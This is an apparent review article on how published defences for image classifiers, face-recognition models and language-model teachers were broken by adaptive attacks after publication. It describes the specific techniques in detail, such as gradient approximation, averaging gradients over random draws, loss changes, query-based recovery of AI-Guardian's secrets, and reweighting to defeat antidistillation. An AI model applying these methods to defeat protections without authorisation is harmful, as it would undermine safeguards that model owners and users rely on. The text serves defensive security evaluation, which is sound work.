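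A low success rate against the original is harder to interpret, but the evaluator can estimate what rate to expect by making adversarial examples on four copies together and testing them on a fifth. Suppose 70% of them fool the fifth copy. If about 70% also fool the original, it behaves like another copy. If only 5% do, the original differs from the copies in some important way that is missing from the training recipe.

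### "You attacked a poor copy"

This is the best reply available to a defender whose weights are private, and it is sometimes correct. It holds when the copy never reached the published accuracy under the original paper's attack, or reached it only under a re-implemented attack that nobody had checked. It also holds when the evaluator guessed a setting that strongly affects robustness, such as λ, and tried only one value. A defender can also fairly reject conclusions about a larger model with extra components, as Fort did, unless the evaluator shows that the same weakness carries over.

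The objection that the original may differ from the copy is weak when the evaluator used the authors' code, matched several published figures on more than one seed, and then saw robust accuracy drop by many times the variation between copies. It is weaker still when the attack identifies a component that masks the gradients and the original also has that component. A defender who still says the original is different should be able to name the difference. If it is a training detail missing from both the paper and the code, then the published method is incomplete, and the claim that others can use it to train robust networks fails even if the original is robust.

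The defender can also easily check whether the attack works on the original model, which the evaluator can't do without the weights. The defender can release the weights so that anyone can repeat the attack or, if that isn't possible, run the evaluator's attack code privately and publish the result.

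## Which defences were broken after publication, and how?

Defensive distillation was an early example of a defence that resisted the attacks in its own paper but was later broken by a better one. Two surveys, from 2018 and 2020, tested 22 more defences from leading machine-learning conferences and found attacks that weakened 20 of them. Most made their gradients useless to an attacker in some way, and several had flaws that can also occur in distilled models.

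### Nine defences from 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences at the 2018 ICLR conference that were presented as robust to white-box attacks but had no mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks broke six of these seven completely and one partly, while staying within the limits set in the original papers.

| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy claimed under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
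|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding: turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations: compress the image or rebuild it from patches of other images | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning: switches off random neurons | CIFAR-10 | – | 0% |
| PixelDefend: moves the image towards one that a generative model finds likely | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
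| Local intrinsic dimensionality: detects adversarial examples from distances to their neighbours | CIFAR-10 | – | 5% |
| Defense-GAN: replaces the image with a similar one from a generative model | MNIST | – | 55% |

With ten levels, thermometer encoding turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000. The encoding jumps from one string of digits to the next as the pixel value changes, so it has no useful derivative. Its developers had tested it with an attack they designed for such encodings. Athalye and colleagues replaced the jumps with a smooth ramp when computing gradients, and their attack reduced accuracy to 0%.

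The developers also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. The new attack reduced that to 30%, well below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for adversarial training without the encoding. The network had learned to resist only the weaker attack it was trained against. The original paper already contained evidence of a problem, since adversarial examples transferred from another network lowered accuracy to 67%, further than the white-box attack did.

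The developers of random resizing tested attacks on a few fixed patterns of resizing and padding, and dismissed an attack on many more patterns as "computationally impossible". But an attack that averaged the gradient over randomly chosen patterns reduced accuracy to 0%, even when it counted as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

Defense-GAN was the only one of these defences to be partly broken. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the images its generative model can produce. A perfect version of the defence would leave those images unchanged, so its accuracy would be 0%. The actual defence searches for a similar image that the model can produce, and errors in that search made the attack fail on 55% of images.

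The two defences that held, Mądry and colleagues' method and cascade adversarial training, were both forms of adversarial training. Cascade adversarial training kept 15% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.015, close to the 16% reported in its paper.

### Thirteen defences from 2020

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defence papers that included an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by their 2020 survey. They still weakened all thirteen defences they chose to attack. They offered their code or adversarial examples to the developers of every defence. One group did not reply, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked.

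The table gives CIFAR-10 results for six of the thirteen, at a limit of about 8/255.

| Defence | Accuracy under earlier attacks | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| ME-Net | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% |
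| Fixed class centres | 24% | under 0.5% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 30% | 11% |

Mixup inference blends the input with other images and averages the results. Its underlying network had 42.5% accuracy without the blending, so the defence added almost nothing.

Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, an essay on the survey, complains that the defences failed in the same way as those of 2018. Many of the papers argued that their defences did more than make the attack's optimisation fail, and Carlini says they were wrong in every case. That is too sweeping for asymmetrical adversarial training, which uses one adversarially trained detector per class. Tramèr and colleagues saw no obvious reason to suspect masked gradients in this defence. The original attack used a poor loss, which raised the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors when it needed to fool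 only one.

### Three flaws that distilled models can share

A defence based on error-correcting codes failed for nearly the same reason as defensive distillation. It gives each class a codeword of ones and zeros and trains a separate network to predict each digit. It then assigns an image to the class whose codeword is closest to the networks' outputs. The developers hoped the networks would differ enough that an attack on one would not fool the others.

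Each network ends in a sigmoid, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. To compute the attack's loss, the code then took a logarithm, applied a softmax, and took another logarithm. This chain is numerically unstable. In 32-bit arithmetic, a sigmoid with an input above about 17 returns exactly 1, so its computed slope, s(1 − s) for output s, is exactly zero. The attack then gets no gradient from that network, even if an adversarial example is nearby.

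The paper reported nearly 40% accuracy at an L∞ limit of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image grey and no ten-class classifier can exceed 10%. This suggests that the defence masked its gradients, but the paper cited the same graph as evidence that it did not, because accuracy fell quickly as the limit grew.

Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoids and the first logarithm and switched to Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, which brought accuracy under attack below 20%. They then ran targeted attacks on each of the nine wrong classes from five random starts, counting a success at any step, which brought accuracy below 5%. Most of the apparent robustness therefore came from the numerical fault, and the rest from an original attack that was not thorough enough.

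The k-winners-take-all defence masks gradients with a function that, according to its paper, "purposely invalidates the neural network model's gradient". A tiny change to the image changes which values survive in each layer. When Tramèr and colleagues plotted the difference between the top two logits, it jumped repeatedly within a change of 0.1% to the input and was roughly constant between jumps. The gradient was therefore correct at each point but useless a short distance away. A student that matches its teacher's gradients only at the training images risks the same problem.

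The original evaluation was based on the assumption that gradient attacks are always stronger than black-box ones. Its black-box test transferred adversarial examples from an independently trained copy, and its attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps. Running PGD for 400 steps did not solve the problem, since the loss fluctuated and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. Averaging gradients over a wider neighbourhood worked, leaving 0.16% accuracy on the adversarially trained network and 0% on the ordinary one, for which the paper had reported 13.1%. An adversarially trained network of the same design without the new function keeps more than 40% accuracy, so the defence removed robustness that the training would otherwise have provided.

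ME-Net discards a random selection of pixels, estimates the missing ones from the rest, and classifies the result. Its developers had tested it with black-box, white-box and adaptive attacks. They used BPDA to approximate gradients through the reconstruction step, but computed each gradient from a single random selection of pixels. Averaging the gradient over 40 selections at each attack step lowered accuracy from 35% to 15%, and from 50% to 32% for the version with adversarial training.

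That 32% is again lower than adversarial training achieves alone, probably because ME-Net was trained with the weaker attack, which uses one random selection per step. Adversarial distillation can also run the risk of training with too weak an attack.

Training on damaged and repaired images seems to have given ME-Net a little real robustness. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked its classifier without the random step, they could not get accuracy below 10%, although the classifier had never been trained on adversarial examples.

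Tramèr and colleagues trained a version of ME-Net that uses a slower way of estimating the missing pixels, without adversarial training, and it kept 13% accuracy under their attack. The same version with adversarial training remains untested, because training it would have taken roughly ten years of processor time and they could not obtain a trained model.

### Sabre: three versions of one defence

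Sabre removes noise from an image before a network classifies it. IEEE Security and Privacy, a leading computer-security conference, accepted the paper for 2024. The paper claimed more than 60% accuracy on MNIST at a perturbation limit of 0.5, where the maximum possible accuracy is 10%. It also reported 94% accuracy under attack and 83% without one.

Sabre's developers said the second result arose because the defence removed noise from the inputs, making them easier to classify. Carlini replied that an "attack" that returned every image unchanged would then leave accuracy at 83%, lower than the attacks in the paper did.

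The cause was a mistake in the evaluation code, according to *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), Carlini's paper on the attack. The code wrapped Sabre's noise removal step in BPDA, which discarded the step's derivative even though it was usable. When Carlini removed the wrapper by changing one line, robust accuracy fell to 0%.

The developers answered that their first code release was incomplete, and published a new version containing a component that the paper did not mention. They said that the component was not fundamental to the method and that a conference paper had no room for such details. Carlini objected that these explanations were inconsistent. If the defence needed the component, the paper should have described it, and if it didn't, the original defence should have withstood attack without it.

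The added component rounds pixel values. This time the evaluation code needed a BPDA wrapper but lacked one. Carlini added it, again by changing one line, and broke the second version.

The changed function also suggests why rounding might work on one dataset and fail on another. The number of decimal places depends on a setting called eps. If eps is the perturbation limit, the function rounds MNIST pixels to whole numbers at a limit of 0.3, making every pixel black or white. This gives real protection because most MNIST pixels start near 0 or 1, and a change of 0.3 cannot move them past 0.5.

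With a perturbation limit of 8/255, the same formula rounds pixel values to the nearest tenth. If the values are evenly spread, about 63% of them lie within 8/255 of a rounding boundary. An attacker can push each of those across the boundary, which changes the network's input by 0.1, more than three times the limit. Rounding to tenths can therefore magnify an attack on colour photographs.

Sabre's developers told Carlini that the component needed another adjustment to work on CIFAR-10. For six weeks, they did not supply the code or describe the adjustment, and they could not say where the paper described it. Carlini emailed them six times and then asked the conference's programme chairs for help, without result. He published his findings on 6 May 2024, two weeks before the conference.

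During those weeks he could not test the claim that a working version existed. Retraining would not have helped, because an evaluator can retrain only a defence that someone has described. His existing breaks applied to code that its developers no longer endorsed. If he had waited longer, the paper would have reached the conference unchallenged.

The code arrived at the end of May with about 300 lines changed, and the paper described none of these changes either. Carlini broke this version by disabling one line.

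### AI-Guardian: a secret that queries reveal

The year before, the same conference had accepted AI-Guardian, a defence with even less plausible figures. AI-Guardian reports that attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time at perturbation limits of 2 and more, although pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so a limit of 1 already lets an attacker replace any image with any other. It also reports a success rate below 15% for attackers who could overwrite the central 90% of the image, which on MNIST contains almost the whole digit.

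AI-Guardian covers certain pixels of an image with a fixed pattern. It trains the network to give such images scrambled labels, then unscrambles the network's output. Attackers can study the network and query the defended system, but the defence depends on their not knowing the pixels, the pattern or the scrambling.

Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, recovered all three of AI-Guardian's secrets. He found the covered pixels by changing one pixel at a time and checking whether the output changed, which takes 785 queries for an MNIST image. He found the label scrambling by looking for the wrong label that was easiest to reach from each class, then fitted the pattern by gradient descent. GPT-4 wrote all the attack code under his direction.

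Carlini first reimplemented AI-Guardian from the paper's description, without the original code, and tested his attack on 100 models he had trained. It recovered the defence's secrets every time. He then ran the attack on the developers' official models with a perturbation limit of 0.25. It produced the chosen wrong class in 92% of attempts and reduced accuracy to 0%, whereas the paper had claimed 98% robustness. The attack transferred from the retrained copies to the originals, as expected for one that exploits the defence's design rather than a particular network's weights. AI-Guardian's developers acknowledged the break.

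### The same pattern in other fields

In October 2026, Smith, Torp and Breuer found in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* that defences against model inversion, like defences against adversarial examples, can defeat an attack without removing the weakness behind it. In a model inversion attack, someone with a face-recognition network's weights tries to reconstruct the faces of people in its training data. The attacker adjusts the input to an image generator until the network recognises the generated face as a particular person. Leakage is the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier identifies correctly.

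Most papers on such defences use one standard attack with fixed settings. Smith and colleagues changed the attack's loss function and multiplied its step size by ten. On the FaceScrub dataset, measured leakage then rose by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59 for all models but one, and the undefended model was among those for which it rose.

| Model | Leakage, standard attack | Leakage, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
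| No defence | 0.823 | 0.969 |
| Trap-MID | 0.401 | 0.873 |
| NegLS | 0.105 | 0.692 |

NegLS suppresses the gradients that the attack uses. One of the new losses counters this by setting the target person's label to about 1.05 instead of 1. The gradient at that person's logit then stays near −0.05 even when the network is completely certain, instead of shrinking to zero as it does on a defensively distilled network.

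The defences still reduce leakage under the adapted attack, but by less. NegLS's advantage over the undefended network shrank from 72 percentage points to 28, and Trap-MID's from 42 to 10. The results also vary by dataset. On CelebA, another face dataset, adapting the attack raised NegLS's leakage only from 0.340 to 0.359.

A second group of defences, antidistillation methods, protects a teacher model from being copied through distillation, whereas defensive and adversarial distillation use distillation to protect a student from adversarial examples. The owner of a language model alters its answers so that a student trained on them learns less, while trying to keep the answers useful to customers.

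The best-known method, antidistillation sampling, makes the teacher favour words that should increase a student's errors. Its original evaluation used a passive student, which gives equal weight to every answer it collects. In *The Distillation Game* (May 2026), Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues also trained an adaptive student, which gives more weight to the answers that help it most. They tested both students on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. Their own defence, Product-of-Experts, requires less computation and mixes the teacher's word probabilities with those of a small model.

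| Teacher | GSM8K, passive student | GSM8K, adaptive student | MATH, passive student | MATH, adaptive student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 57% | 57% | 15% | 15% |
| Antidistillation sampling | 34% | 52% | 9% | 13% |
| Product-of-Experts | 39% | 49% | 9% | 13% |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the passive student's accuracy by 23 points but the adaptive student's by only 5, about as much as the teacher lost by using the defence. The adaptive student made no extra queries and only reweighted answers it already had, so a more determined copier could probably do better.

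Two other papers support this. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, raised the student's accuracy significantly just by deleting repetitive passages from the teacher's answers before training. They argue that nobody can say whether such a defence works without specifying what the copier can do. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, report that the defence's effect can largely disappear if the student receives further training.

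### The cases sorted by cause

Most of the failures fall into five groups, although some defences belong in more than one.

| Cause | Cases | What the successful attack did |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical error | Defensive distillation, error-correcting codes | Rescaled the logits or removed the unstable step |
| Non-differentiable part | Thermometer encoding, some input transformations, k-winners-take-all | Used a smooth substitute or averaged gradients over nearby points |
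| Randomness | Activation pruning, random resizing, ME-Net, "Ensemble everything everywhere" | Averaged gradients over many random draws |
| Weak loss | Fixed class centres, asymmetrical adversarial training, NegLS | Chose a loss that matched the attacker's goal |
| Faulty code | Sabre | Corrected the evaluation code |

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN run long computations for each image, which make gradients vanish or explode. AI-Guardian and antidistillation sampling failed for a different reason. Their evaluations assumed that attackers would not take easy steps such as querying the system for its secret or ignoring unhelpful training data.

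In nearly all these cases, the attacker made a small change to a known method, which someone looking for the fault could have made before publication. Carlini's 2020 essay suggests that authors often don't look because a researcher who has spent six months on a defence gains nothing by breaking it, since conferences rarely accept negative results. Reviewers also miss faults, because each of the three main machine-learning conferences was receiving 50 to 100 defence papers at a time, more than the few specialists in attacks could check.

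### How researchers chose the defences

These cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate for defences in general, because researchers didn't choose most of them at random. The 2018 survey comes closest to a fair sample because it covered every paper of a certain kind at one conference. Its figure of seven out of nine is therefore meaningful for that conference and year.

For the 2020 survey, Tramèr and colleagues picked defences that illustrated different ideas, and took only one when several seemed likely to fail in the same way. They chose the defences before attacking them and reported every result, so they left out no failed attacks. They broke all thirteen, but the group was still hand-picked. The selection of AI-Guardian was more one-sided, since Carlini writes that he chose it partly because it was "obviously insecure", at a time when researchers were publishing hundreds of defences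 a year.

Carlini also took part in both surveys and in the attacks on Sabre and AI-Guardian. Much of this record therefore reflects what he and his colleagues thought worth attacking. A defence missing from it may be robust, or nobody may have tried to break it. Failed attacks are also less likely to be published than successful ones. Several of the flaws could occur in a distilled student, but neither survey included one.
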